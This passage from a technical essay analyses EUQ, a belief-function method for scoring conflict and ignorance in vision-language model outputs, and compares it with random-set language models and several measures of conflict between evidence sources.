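A positive weight supports token k, while a negative weight supports the set of all other tokens without favouring any of them. For example, a feature that counts against "chair" supports "bench" and "dog" only as members of that set, and doesn't favour one over the other.

We again sum the positive and negative weights separately for each token, which gives wₖ⁺ and wₖ⁻. To recover the softmax function, we only need each token's plausibility. Under Dempster's rule, the combined plausibility of a single hypothesis is proportional to the product of its plausibilities under each source.

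Evidence for any other token l multiplies the plausibility of token k by exp(−wₗ⁺). Multiplying these factors for every token except k gives a result proportional to exp(wₖ⁺), because the product over all tokens is the same constant for each k and only k's own factor is missing. Evidence against token k multiplies its plausibility by exp(−wₖ⁻), and evidence against other tokens leaves it alone. Altogether,

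Pl(k) ∝ exp(wₖ⁺ − wₖ⁻) = exp(hₖ)

where hₖ is the logit. Dividing by the total over all tokens gives the softmax probabilities.

With more than two answers, the coefficients are ambiguous as well as the constants. If we add the same number to a feature's coefficient for every token, all the logits change by the same amount and the probabilities stay the same. Under the least commitment principle, we remove this ambiguity by subtracting the feature's average coefficient over the vocabulary from each of its coefficients. The weights that a feature gives to all the tokens then sum to zero, so a feature that supports some tokens must count against others.

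### The EUQ algorithm

Huang and colleagues apply this interpretation to each token that a vision-language model generates. Let I be the number of features and K the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

1. **Record the features.** Save the numbers z₁ to z_I that enter the output layer, along with the layer's coefficients.
2. **Build the evidence matrix.** Use the least commitment principle to compute a signed weight wᵢₖ for every pair of feature and token, which makes I × K weights.
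3. **Separate support from opposition.** Put the positive weights in one matrix and the sizes of the negative weights in another.
4. **First fusion.** For each token, add the weights in each matrix over all the features. The results are wₖ⁺, the total evidence for token k, and wₖ⁻, the total evidence against it.
5. **Second fusion.** Combine the K mass functions that support single tokens into one mass function with Dempster's rule, and do the same for the K mass functions that oppose single tokens.
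6. **Compute the scores.** CF is the degree of conflict between the two results of step 5. IG adds up the mass that the opposing mass functions leave on the whole frame after step 4.
7. **Average.** Take the mean of each score over all the tokens in the answer.

Done naively, step 5 would require a program to list every subset of the vocabulary. The following formulas give the scores directly:

ηₖ⁺ = (exp(wₖ⁺) − 1) / (Σ exp(wₗ⁺) − K + 1)

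ηₖ⁻ = 1 − exp(−wₖ⁻) / (1 − Π (1 − exp(−wₗ⁻)))

CF = Σ ηₖ⁺ηₖ⁻

IG = Σ exp(−wₖ⁻)

The sum and the product inside the first two formulas run over every token l, and the sums for CF and IG run over every token k. ηₖ⁺ is the mass on token k after we combine all the supporting evidence. ηₖ⁻ is the belief, after we combine all the opposing evidence, that the right token is not k. Their product is large when the model has strong evidence both for and against the same token.

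The next table shows two pictures that lead to the same logits by different routes, with a vocabulary of only three tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Picture A: for / against | Picture B: for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 0.81 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| no | 0.5 | 0.18 | 2 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0 |
| maybe | −2.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 / 3 | 0 / 2.5 |

For picture A, CF is 0.38 and IG is 0.64. For picture B, CF is 0 because no evidence opposes a token that also has support, and IG is 2.08 because there is less evidence. Either score distinguishes the two pictures, which the probabilities can't do.

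Picture B also shows that CF is narrower than "conflict" suggests. It measures only the conflict between the combined supporting evidence and the combined opposing evidence. The support for "yes" and the support for "no" also conflict, because only one answer can be right. The degree of that conflict is 0.34, but the second fusion discards it by normalising before CF is calculated.

### Where the published formula departs from the proof

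The evidence matrix that Huang and colleagues print is not the one that follows from Denœux's solution. Where his formula has the average value of each feature, theirs has its current value. Most of the terms then cancel, and the weight becomes

wᵢₖ = āₖzᵢ

where āₖ is the average of token k's adjusted coefficients over all the features. If a programmer followed this literally, the weights would no longer show which features favour which tokens. They would also no longer add up to the logit, so combining them would not reproduce the model's probabilities. The 2025 paper that preceded EUQ contains the same substitution.

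The proof in the EUQ paper's appendix does use averages, but its last step treats a quantity that varies across features as if it were constant, which also makes the total wrong. These may be mistakes in the write-up that don't affect the software. Anyone who implements EUQ from the paper should check that the weights for each token add up to its logit, apart from a constant shared by all tokens.

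Another difference is that Denœux averages each feature over a whole data set, while the appendix by Huang and colleagues averages it over the tokens of the answer being scored. The monitor therefore needs no reference data. But when an answer has only one token, each feature equals its own average, so under Denœux's formula every feature receives the same share of the logit. No token can then have evidence both for and against it, and CF is zero whatever the picture contains. A one-word answer usually ends with an invisible end marker, and counting this as a second token would avoid the problem, though two tokens are too few for a reliable average. Averages from a large set of earlier answers would be safer.

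### What it costs to run

EUQ uses only the forward pass, the single run of the network that the model already makes to write each token. The extra work is building the evidence matrix and adding up its entries. For a model with 4,000 features and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrix holds 400 million weights for each written token, about the same as the number of multiplications the output layer already performs.

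In tests by Huang and colleagues, IG took about 0.0045 seconds per example to compute, roughly five times as long as CF. Predictive entropy, a simpler measure of how spread out the token probabilities are, took about 0.000003 seconds. EUQ takes little time compared with running the model, but much more than predictive entropy.

In the code Huang and colleagues released, one script generates the answers and saves the features, and a second script computes the scores afterwards. Both the averages in the evidence matrix and the mean over tokens require a complete answer. A monitor using EUQ as published can therefore withhold a finished answer but can't stop one while the model is generating it.

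### What the ignorance score leaves out

Huang and colleagues first describe ignorance in the usual way, as mass on the whole frame, which would shrink with evidence for any answer. IG instead sums exp(−wₖ⁻) over the whole vocabulary, where wₖ⁻ includes only the evidence against token k. A token with no evidence against it adds 1, however much support it has, while a token with strong evidence against it adds almost 0. IG is therefore roughly a count of the tokens with no evidence against them, and it can be as large as the vocabulary.

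Supporting evidence does affect IG indirectly, because each feature's weights sum to zero over the vocabulary, so support for one token has to be balanced by opposition to others. But that opposition can be spread so thinly that IG barely changes. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one with a supporting weight of 20 and the other 99,999 sharing the opposing weight of 20 equally. The model gives the favoured token a probability of 0.9998, and combining all the evidence would leave practically no mass on the whole frame. Yet IG is about 99,980, compared with 100,000 if there were no evidence at all.

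The large numbers do no harm in themselves, because a monitor only has to rank answers by score or compare each score with a threshold. But an operator might take a high score to mean that the model has no information about the question, when it may have plenty of evidence for its answer and little against each of the thousands of irrelevant alternatives. The mass on the whole frame after both fusions would be closer to the ordinary meaning of ignorance. However, it shrinks exponentially with the total weight of evidence, and with thousands of features it might be too close to zero to be useful for ranking.

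Huang and colleagues don't discuss why they left out the supporting evidence. They argue only that weaker opposing evidence indicates a lack of reliable information. Experiments are needed to tell whether IG is nevertheless a good alarm, since a score can rank answers well even if its name describes it badly.

### Applying the scores to earlier layers

The same arithmetic works for any layer that multiplies its inputs by coefficients and adds the results. Huang and colleagues used it to track CF and IG across the layers of four vision-language models. IG tended to fall from the early layers to the later ones, while CF tended to rise. Huang and colleagues suggest that the later layers contain more relevant information, and that different features increasingly support competing answers.

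The belief-function reading is much weaker for these inner layers. A frame has to list mutually exclusive hypotheses, and tokens meet that condition because the model writes only one at a time. The outputs of an inner layer are features, and any number of them can be large at once. Denœux's equivalence also requires a softmax or logistic function at the end, which these layers don't have. CF and IG may still be useful statistics there, but we can't interpret them as conflict and ignorance about the next token.

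### How EUQ developed from a conflict-only monitor

The 2025 monitor by Huang and colleagues extended a paper they had presented in 2024 at BELIEF, a conference on belief functions. The 2024 paper already contained most of the algorithm, including the evidence matrix, the least commitment principle and both fusions. Its score for each token was the degree of conflict, called CF in EUQ.

At that stage, the researchers expected a single number to reflect several kinds of problem. A blurred photograph or a vague question gives the model too little information, while a question that doesn't fit the picture gives it contradictory information. They reasoned that both would appear as conflict among the features just before the output layer. The table for two answers gives a reason to doubt this, because when information is missing, both totals are small, and so is κ.

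EUQ drops that assumption and adds IG as a separate score. It also leaves out the output layer's constants, on the grounds that most are close to zero in these models. Huang and colleagues also widened the range of problems beyond hallucinations to include harmful requests, manipulated images and pictures unlike the training data.

### Training a model to output belief functions

Another approach is to train a network to output a mass function directly. Evidential deep learning does this, putting mass only on single classes and on the whole frame. With three classes, that gives four possible masses, compared with seven for a mass function on all the non-empty subsets. Huang and colleagues consider it an advantage of EUQ that combining its evidence can put mass on any subset. For a large vocabulary, this advantage is smaller than it seems, because all those masses follow from two totals per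 token, wₖ⁺ and wₖ⁻.

Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, train language models to give belief values to groups of tokens as well as to single tokens. They illustrate why with the sentence "Joe likes to play ___". An ordinary model may give "baseball" and "basketball" a probability of 0.5 each. That split is right if Joe likes both games equally, but if he likes only one and the model has no information about which, the whole mass should be on the pair.

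A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ subsets, far too many for any output layer. Mubashar and colleagues therefore select a limited number of sets by clustering tokens with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. They train the model to assign a belief of 1 to every set that contains the true next token and 0 to every other set. Two penalties discourage negative masses and masses that sum to more than 1. To choose a token, the method divides the mass of each set equally among its tokens, which gives each token an ordinary probability. It measures uncertainty either by the entropy of those probabilities or by the width of the probability range that the belief function allows.

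Under the training target, the best belief value for any set, over many examples, is the probability that the next token is in it. The belief in "baseball or basketball" would then equal the sum of the beliefs in the two words, with no mass left for the pair. A perfectly trained model's output would therefore never indicate ignorance about which of two similar tokens is right, and any mass that remains on groups comes from imperfect learning. The method may need this leftover mass, since imperfect learning is one source of the uncertainty it is supposed to detect, but the training does not determine how much mass the pair should have.

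The trained methods avoid the arbitrary division of constants because the network outputs the masses directly. But both random-set models and evidential deep learning need training for this purpose, and neither provides separate sources between which to measure κ.

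## Which faults the conflict score inherits

The veto does not affect EUQ because the weights in a network's output layer are finite. The other faults of Dempster's rule affect EUQ's conflict score (CF) in altered forms. Treating a network's features as evidence also adds a new fault, because the amount of conflict depends on choices that don't affect the model's output. The worked cases below are hypothetical and follow from the published formulas, not from measurements on a real model.

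### Why no feature can veto a token

Zadeh's paradox requires each doctor to give zero probability to the other's main diagnosis. A feature in an output layer can't rule out a token in this way unless its weight is infinite, because a feature with weight w always leaves a mass of exp(−|w|) on the whole frame. For example, a feature with a weight of −10 for "chair" multiplies that token's plausibility by 0.000045, but another feature with a weight of +10 cancels the effect exactly.

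The logarithmic scale also makes the result less fragile. In the doctors example, the result depended on whether the rival diagnosis had a mass of 0.00001 or 0.001. Expressed as weights, the two masses differ by 4.6, which is too large to overlook.

Near-total conflict can still cause numerical problems. According to *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026), Dempster's rule makes training unstable because its derivative contains the factor 1/(1 − κ)². At κ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000. EUQ avoids this because it involves no training. The model's answer is also unaffected, because 1 − κ cancels out of the softmax probabilities.

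The scores are more prone to overflow, because the formula for CF contains exp(wₖ⁺), where wₖ⁺ is the total evidence for token k. Huang and colleagues' released software supports models in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. exp(wₖ⁺) exceeds that limit when wₖ⁺ is above about 11.1. The formula also sums exp(wₗ⁺) over the whole vocabulary, and each term is at least 1, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the sum exceeds the limit whatever the evidence. A program therefore has to compute the scores in a larger format, even if the model itself runs in FP16.

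A 32-bit format raises the limit for a single exponential to a weight of about 88, but rounding can still have the same effect as a veto. Once the evidence against a token exceeds about 17, the computer rounds 1 − exp(−wₖ⁻) to exactly 1. If this happens for every token, the program calculates that the opposing evidence is in complete conflict and divides by zero. With 4,000 features and an average absolute weight of 0.01, each token has a total of 40, or about 20 on each side if the two sides balance, which is already above 17. Working with logarithms throughout, as careful softmax programs do, prevents both errors.

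### Two normalisations before the score

EUQ normalises the supporting evidence and the opposing evidence separately before it computes CF, so the score covers only part of the total conflict.

Let κ⁺ be the conflict within the supporting evidence and κ⁻ the conflict within the opposing evidence. Each combination keeps a fraction of the mass equal to one minus its conflict, and these fractions multiply. Since the order of combination makes no difference to the final amount, the total conflict κ among all the evidence satisfies

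1 − κ = (1 − κ⁺)(1 − κ⁻)(1 − CF)

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum of weights of conflict:

−ln(1 − κ) = −ln(1 − κ⁺) − ln(1 − κ⁻) − ln(1 − CF)

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "chair", "bench" and "dog", and the model has three features. The first gives the tokens weights of 1.5, 1.5 and −3. The second favours "chair" over "bench", with weights of 1.5, −1.5 and 0, and the third favours "bench" over "chair", with weights of −1.5, 1.5 and 0. The evidence for the three tokens totals 3, 3 and 0, and the evidence against them totals 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The model gives "chair" and "bench" a probability of about 0.5 each.

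| Part of the conflict | Degree | Weight of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Within the supporting evidence (κ⁺) | 0.90 | 2.33 |
| Within the opposing evidence (κ⁻) | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Between support and opposition (CF) | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Total (κ) | 0.98 | 3.81 |

CF therefore accounts for 0.62 of a total weight of 3.81, or about 16 per cent. Most of the conflict is between the support for "chair" and the support for "bench", and EUQ discards that part.

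CF was zero for picture B earlier, and it can be zero even when the rival tokens have much stronger support. Suppose instead that the model has two features, whose weights for "chair", "bench" and "dog" are 3, 0 and −3 for the first and 0, 3 and −3 for the second. The first is a clear sign of a chair, and the second is an equally clear sign of a bench. The probabilities of "chair" and "bench" are again about 0.5 each, and κ⁺ is still 0.90. But neither feature opposes "chair" or "bench", and neither supports "dog", so CF is zero, even though an operator might well expect a conflict alarm here.

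There is a good reason to discard some of this conflict, however. Le Hégarat-Mascle, André and Reynaud point out in *On the interest of having different combination rules* that unnormalised conflict grows with the number of sources. A language model's vocabulary makes this growth extreme. If each of 100,000 tokens has a supporting weight of 0.01, κ⁺ is so close to 1 that its first 431 decimal places are nines. The total κ would be practically 1 for every answer, so it couldn't be used to rank them.

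A monitor can still measure competition between tokens despite these faults. It could record the three weights of conflict separately, because they are logarithms and remain usable when κ itself rounds to 1. To stop thousands of irrelevant tokens from dominating κ⁺, it could measure the conflict among only the few most probable tokens. In the second case above, a check restricted to "chair" and "bench" would still give the value of 0.90 that CF misses.

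### More support can mean more conflict

With two possible answers, we can also calculate κ directly from the total weights for "yes" and "no", as Denœux does. But once both totals are fairly large, κ is close to 1 and hardly responds to further evidence, a problem we can call saturation.

Suppose the evidence for "yes" and the evidence for "no" each total 5. The probability of "yes" is then 0.5, and κ is 0.987. If we raise the evidence for "yes" to 10, the probability and κ both rise to 0.993. The question is nearly settled, yet the degree of conflict is higher than when the evidence was evenly balanced. This happens because κ is the product of the supports for the two sides, so if there is any evidence for "no", more evidence for "yes" always increases κ.

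The weight of conflict has no ceiling at 1, but it ranks answers in the same order as the conflict score. It is never above the smaller of the two totals and never more than 0.69 below it, so it mainly measures how strong the weaker side is. It might be useful to an operator who wants to know whether there is substantial evidence against an answer, but the probability is better for judging whether the evidence leaves the answer in doubt.

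Because EUQ normalises before it measures conflict, CF behaves differently. With two tokens, each piece of evidence for "yes" counts half as support for "yes" and half as opposition to "no". If a is half the total for "yes" and b is half the total for "no", EUQ's formula becomes

CF = 2(exp(a) − 1)(exp(b) − 1) / (exp(a) + exp(b) − 1)²

The table applies both measures to the same evidence.

| Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" | Probability of "yes" | κ | CF |
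|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.987 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 5 | almost 1 | 0.993 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 0.14 |

CF falls when the evidence for "yes" rises from 5 to 10, as an operator would expect from a measure of doubt. Discarding conflict therefore solves the saturation problem for two tokens.

But it also removes most of what made the conflict score different from a probability. The two cases with a probability of 0.5 have similar CF values, and so do the two with a probability of 0.993. As the totals grow, CF depends increasingly on the difference between them, which the softmax probability already measures. In the limit, CF for two tokens is another way of expressing the model's confidence.

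The third row also shows that CF can be insensitive to a dissenting source. Evidence of 5 for "no" would be strong by itself, but when the evidence for "yes" is 50, CF is below one in a billion. If a few features respond to a problem that the rest of the network misses, CF would not detect their opposition, though κ might.

### Zadeh's doctors inside an output layer

With more than two tokens, CF can again be higher for a confident answer than for an uncertain one. The supporting and opposing evidence can play the parts of Zadeh's two doctors. Suppose a vocabulary consists of "stool", "chair" and "bench", and four features give these weights:

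| Feature | Stool | Chair | Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −18 | 0 |
| 2 | −14 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| 4 | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| Total for | 18 | 23 | 7 |
| Total against | 14 | 25 | 9 |
| Logit | 4 | −2 | −2 |

The supporting evidence alone gives "chair" a probability of 0.993 and "stool" 0.007. The opposing evidence alone, converted to probabilities, gives "bench" 0.993, "stool" 0.007 and "chair" almost zero. Combining the two gives "stool" a probability of 0.995. Like the tumour in Zadeh's example, "stool" gets the highest probability because it is the only answer that neither side makes extremely implausible.

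CF is above 0.9999 here, compared with 0.46 for the earlier even split between "chair" and "bench". A high CF therefore doesn't mean the model is undecided. An alarm may still be reasonable, because the confident answer depends on very large weights almost cancelling out, and a modest error in one of them could change it. For example, increasing feature 2's weights by half, to −21 and 21, would make "chair" the most probable answer.

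No published work measures how often a trained model produces such a pattern. The example requires totals in the tens, which thousands of small weights can easily reach, but it also requires support and opposition to favour different tokens by wide margins. Comparing CF with the model's confidence on each answer would show whether these cases occur often enough to matter.

### The same output with different amounts of conflict

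All these calculations also depend on how we divide the output layer's constants among the features. Two features give "yes" a probability of 0.5 whether their weights are 0 and 0, 1 and −1, or 5 and −5, but κ is 0 in the first case, 0.40 in the second and 0.99 in the third.

Of these three pairs, the least commitment principle selects 0 and 0. If we applied it separately to each picture, it would always remove the conflict. Denœux avoids this by fitting the same constants to a whole data set.

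Suppose the unadjusted contributions of two features are 5 and −5 for one picture, and −5 and 5 for another. Each feature averages zero over the two pictures, so the constants can't reduce the weights, and κ stays at 0.99 for both pictures. If the contributions were instead 5 and −5 for both pictures, the constants would cancel them, and κ would be zero. A conflict score of this kind therefore detects unusual disagreement, but misses it when two parts of a model contradict each other in the same way on every input.

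Besides the choice of constants, the weights are ambiguous because each one is a net value. A weight of 1 might mean that a feature contains no evidence against a token, or that it contains evidence of 8 for the token and 7 against it. *Evidential Sparsification of Multimodal Latent Spaces in Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2020), which applies Denœux's weights to another type of generative model, states the necessary assumption that evidence supports a class or its complement, but not both. This simplification is reasonable, but it hides any conflict within a single feature.

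A harder problem is deciding what counts as a feature. Suppose two features average zero over the data and have the values 3 and −2 for a particular picture. The output layer adds them, so their weights are 3 and −2, the logit is 1 and κ is 0.82. We could rewrite the network to use the sum and the difference of these features. These would have the values 1 and 5, and the output layer would multiply them by 1 and 0. The logit would stay the same for every picture, but the weights for this one would be 1 and 0, and κ would be zero.

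The least commitment principle doesn't resolve this, because it divides the constants among whatever features we give it. It is fair to dismiss the rewritten network as artificial if the trained network's own features correspond to separate pieces of information, such as a chair's legs and its back. Denœux's equivalence doesn't show that they do, and it holds equally well for the rewritten network.

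Overcounting takes a different form here for the same reason. Suppose two features are almost copies of each other, and training has given them coefficients of 10 and −9. When both are one unit above average, their weights are 10 and −9, and κ is 0.9998. Merging them into one feature with a coefficient of 1 would leave the output almost unchanged but reduce κ to zero. Training sets the coefficients together, so the model doesn't count the shared information twice when it chooses an answer, but the conflict score treats the copies as two independent pieces of evidence in strong conflict.

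### What happens when the answer is one token long

If we follow the appendix of the EUQ paper, every feature receives an equal share of the logit when an answer has only one token. With I features,

wᵢₖ = hₖ / I

Here hₖ is the logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. All the features now agree about each token, so CF is zero. For logits of 1.5, 1.5 and −3, the support for the first token still conflicts with the support for the second (κ⁺ = 0.60), but EUQ discards this conflict before computing CF.

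The ignorance score doesn't fully make up for this. When the weights are equal, a token adds 1 to IG if its logit is positive and exp(hₖ) if its logit is negative, so IG depends only on the logits. Pictures A and B in the earlier example had the same logits but different evidence. Under exact least commitment over one token, both would have a CF of 0 and an IG of 2.08, so the scores would not show the difference that EUQ was designed to measure.

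This follows from the method described in the appendix, but other formulas in the paper give different results. Here aᵢₖ is the adjusted coefficient that connects feature i to token k, and āₖ is its average over all features.

| Version | Weight for a one-token answer | CF |
|---|---|---|
| Exact least commitment over the answer | hₖ / I | Always 0 |
| Solution printed in the main text | āₖzᵢ | Usually above 0 |
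| Componentwise solution near the end of the proof | (2aᵢₖ − āₖ)zᵢ | Usually above 0 |

The last two versions differ because a term changes sign between consecutive lines of the proof. With the sign used in the componentwise solution, the constants add to each feature's contribution when they should offset it, which roughly doubles the evidence.

In the main text's version, a token with a positive āₖ receives support in proportion to the sum of all the positive features and opposition in proportion to the sum of all the negative ones. For a token with a negative āₖ, the reverse is true. The coefficients are the same for every picture, so two pictures with the same two sums would have the same CF, even if completely different features were active. The score might still indicate that the network's activity is unusual, but it couldn't identify a contradiction between particular pieces of evidence.

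The origin of this formula is clearer in Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper on the conflict-only monitor, which sets up the least commitment problem for the features of one token at a time. The exact solution to that problem would give equal weights and no conflict between support and opposition for any token, however long the answer. On this reading, the score can be nonzero only because the printed solution contains an algebraic slip. It multiplies each feature by an average coefficient, whereas the exact solution averages the products of features and coefficients.

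The main text of the EUQ paper also omits a condition from the 2025 version. It minimises the squared weights with the coefficients free and the constants required only to have the right sums. Taken literally, this would allow the coefficients to cancel the constants and leave no evidence. The 2025 paper prevents this by tying the coefficients to those of the output layer. The EUQ proof uses the same tie in deriving the solution, so the omission is probably just a mistake in stating the problem.

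The published results suggest that the experiments did not use exact least commitment over one token. Huang and colleagues told the models to answer only yes or no in the tests with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead a model. CF reached an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.92 on the four models. Exact least commitment would have made CF zero for every answer, and the resulting ties would have made AUROC exactly 0.5. The software may have used the formula in the main text, taken its averages from an outside data set or included an end marker as a second token. An outside data set is less likely because the setup instructions require the output layer's coefficients but don't mention a file of reference averages.

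Including an end marker would make CF positive but change what it measures. With two tokens, each feature is as far above its average at one position as it is below it at the other. Apart from a small constant, a feature that supports "yes" when the model writes the answer must therefore oppose "yes" when it writes the end marker. A feature that strongly favours "yes" at both positions counts as almost no evidence. CF would then depend on how the network's state changes between the two positions, which may have little to do with the picture.

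Longer answers reduce this effect but don't remove it. Suppose a model begins two answers to the same question with "Yes", then stops in one and adds an explanation in the other. Its features and probabilities when it writes "Yes" are identical in both, but the averages include the later tokens, so the conflict score for "Yes" can differ. Using averages from earlier answers would also avoid this problem and let the monitor score each token as the model writes it.

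### Does a useful ranking need the right interpretation?

Huang and colleagues' best reply is that the score works. Averaged over their models and types of problem, CF had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the best existing method they tested. An operator needs only a good ranking to send the most suspicious answers to a person, and the algebra above does not rule one out.

But the reply doesn't support everything the researchers conclude from the scores. Because CF detects hallucinations better than IG does, they suggest that internal conflicts are a likely cause of hallucinations. That inference requires CF to measure conflict inside the model. If rewriting the features can change the score without changing any output, a high CF is weak evidence about the cause of an error. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't rely on CF and IG to decide whether the model needs a clearer picture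 or has contradictory information.

An interpretation would also give engineers some reason to expect the score to work on a new model. Without one, they have to retest it whenever they change the model, the type of question or the length of the answers. They also need to compare it with simpler statistics, including the sums of the positive and negative features, which fully determine CF under the formula in the main text.

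Researchers could test the interpretation by replacing the features with random mixtures of them, adjusting the output layer to keep every probability the same, and recomputing CF from the new weights. If CF ranked answers just as well as before, its success could not depend on conflict between the original features. If it did much worse, that would support the view that the features the network learned are meaningful units of evidence, which the mathematics alone can't establish.

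## Whether the degree of conflict measures disagreement

A monitor that raises an alarm when κ is high relies on κ being high when sources disagree and low when they agree. κ can fail to behave this way even with well-chosen sources. Suppose two detectors each put a mass of 0.5 on "sound" and 0.5 on "faulty". They agree completely, but κ is 0.5 because half of the multiplied mass comes from pairing "sound" with "faulty".

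### High conflict between identical sources

The problem grows with the number of hypotheses. If two sources both spread their mass evenly over n hypotheses, κ is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 when n is 10. *New Approach to Conflicts within and between Belief Functions* (Daniel, 2009) gives the example of two sources that both describe a six-sided die as fair, where κ is 5/6.

κ is the chance that two hypotheses differ when we draw one at random from each source, using that source's masses as probabilities. It can therefore be high even when the sources agree. For example, if two people both say a die is fair, they assign the same probability to each face, but κ is 5/6 because two random draws from six equally likely faces differ that often.

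More copies generally raise κ further, as Martin notes in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017). For the evenly split detector, three copies give a κ of 0.75 and ten give 0.998.

A distance has to be zero between identical things, so κ isn't one. When both sources put all their mass on single hypotheses, a little algebra shows what else κ contains:

κ(m₁, m₂) = ½ [κ(m₁, m₁) + κ(m₂, m₂)] + ½ Σ (m₁(x) − m₂(x))², summing over all hypotheses x

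The first term is the conflict between each source and a copy of itself, averaged over the sources. It depends only on how widely each source spreads its mass. The second term depends on the difference between the sources. If one detector assigns 0.6 to "sound" and 0.4 to "faulty", and another assigns 0.8 and 0.2, κ is 0.44. The spread within the detectors accounts for 0.40 of this, and the difference between them for only 0.04.

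When a source divides its mass among rival hypotheses, as a probe does when it outputs a probability, κ between two copies of it is above zero even though they agree. This doesn't happen with simple mass functions, like those EUQ builds from single features, for which κ between two copies is zero.

### Distances as a supplement or a replacement

In 2006, Weiru Liu proposed reporting κ together with a distance. Jousselme and Maupin (2010), in *On some properties of distances in evidence theory*, describe the pair. The distance compares betting probabilities, which come from dividing the mass of each set equally among its members:

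BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|, over all A that contain x

Liu's distance is the largest difference between the two sources' betting probabilities for any set of hypotheses. The two evenly split detectors have a κ of 0.5 but a distance of 0. An operator who reacts only when both numbers are high would not react to these detectors.

Another distance, which Jousselme and two colleagues published in 2001, compares the masses directly:

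d_J(m₁, m₂) = √( ½ Σ [m₁(A) − m₂(A)] [m₁(B) − m₂(B)] |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ), summing over all pairs of sets A and B

The fraction is the Jaccard index, the number of hypotheses in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical sets, 0 for sets with nothing in common, and ½ for {sound} and the frame {sound, faulty}. Moving mass from "sound" to the frame therefore changes the distance less than moving it to "faulty". *A proof for the positive definiteness of the Jaccard index matrix* (Bouchard, Jousselme and Doré, 2015) proves that d_J is a true distance. For sources that support only single hypotheses, the square of d_J is the second term in the formula for κ above.

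The table applies the measures to five pairs of sources. Each source's masses are in the order sound, faulty, frame.

| Source 1 | Source 2 | κ | Betting distance | d_J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

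Daniel uses the masses in the second and third rows to argue that difference and conflict are distinct. All three measures are higher in the second row, where both sources favour "sound", than in the third, where they favour different answers. His own measure is zero when both sources favour the same answer, and otherwise equals the difference between their normalised plausibilities. It gives 0 for the second row and 0.12 for the third. But a small change near an even split can shift it sharply. If one source gives "sound" 0.99 and the other's value drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the conflict jumps from 0 to 0.50.

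The fourth row shows a worse problem with distances. The second source has no information, so it can't contradict the first, but d_J is 0.71. Replacing "faulty" with a list of nine specific faults would raise d_J to 0.95 without adding information to either source. A monitor that used d_J as its conflict score might raise an alarm whenever one detector provided no information.

To fix this, Martin multiplies the distance d_J by one minus a degree of inclusion, which is the share of one source's sets that lie inside sets the other source supports. The conflict with an ignorant source is then zero, as it should be. But in the more lenient of his two versions, a set counts as included if any set the other source supports contains it, however little mass that set has. The whole frame contains every set, so a source that put 0.001 of its mass on the frame could never conflict with any other source.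 Discounting Zadeh's doctors by 1 per cent, for example, would reduce their conflict to zero.

### Conflict within a source and between sources

Destercke and Burger (2012), in *Revisiting the Notion of Conflicting Belief Functions*, worked out what a measure of conflict should do before choosing one. They began with sources that each name a single set. Such sources conflict if the sets don't overlap. To extend this to mass functions, they required a measure of conflict to:

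- reach its maximum only when nothing one source supports overlaps with anything the other supports, and its minimum only when the sources don't conflict;
- give the same value whichever source comes first;
- never rise when a source becomes less specific;
- add no conflict when one source is completely ignorant;
- assume nothing about how the sources depend on each other without evidence.

These axioms don't require identical sources to have zero conflict. Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah (2019), in *Several shades of conflict*, confirm that κ satisfies the axioms when the sources are independent. They add a requirement from Destercke and Burger's later work, that splitting a hypothesis into finer ones should leave the conflict unchanged. Distances fail this test, as the list of nine faults showed. Distances also fail the specificity test, because d_J is 0 when two sources are both certain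 of "sound" but rises to 0.71 if one of them becomes ignorant.

The last axiom in the list explains the two evenly split detectors. Suppose each detector indicates "sound" in half of all cases and "faulty" in the other half. If both read the same signal, they always agree, and the conflict is 0. If one always reads the opposite of the other, the conflict is 1. Destercke and Burger show that any value in between is also possible. The figure of 0.5 comes from multiplying the masses, which assumes that the detectors are independent. Probes trained on the same activations are unlikely to be independent.

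Destercke and Burger also consider a second measure, one minus the highest plausibility that any single hypothesis has after the combination. For the evenly split detectors, it ranges from 0.5 to 1 depending on how the detectors are related, and it can't reach 0 because each detector is undecided by itself. Destercke and Burger conclude that κ is the better measure of conflict between sources, since the second measure also reflects inconsistency within each source. Daniel applies the same formula to one source at a time to measure its internal conflict, which is 5/6 for the fair die. An engineer can do this before combining the sources to check whether a high κ might come from undecided sources.

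κ can also be too low. In another of Destercke and Burger's examples, which we can restate with a chair, a bench and a dog, one source puts 0.6 on {chair, bench} and 0.4 on {chair, dog}. The other puts 0.5 on {bench, dog} and 0.5 on the whole frame. Every set of the first source overlaps with every set of the second, so κ is 0. But the first source finds "chair" the most plausible answer and the second finds it the least plausible. The second measure gives 0.4. Daniel and Kratochvíl (2020), in *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions*, study conflicts of this kind.

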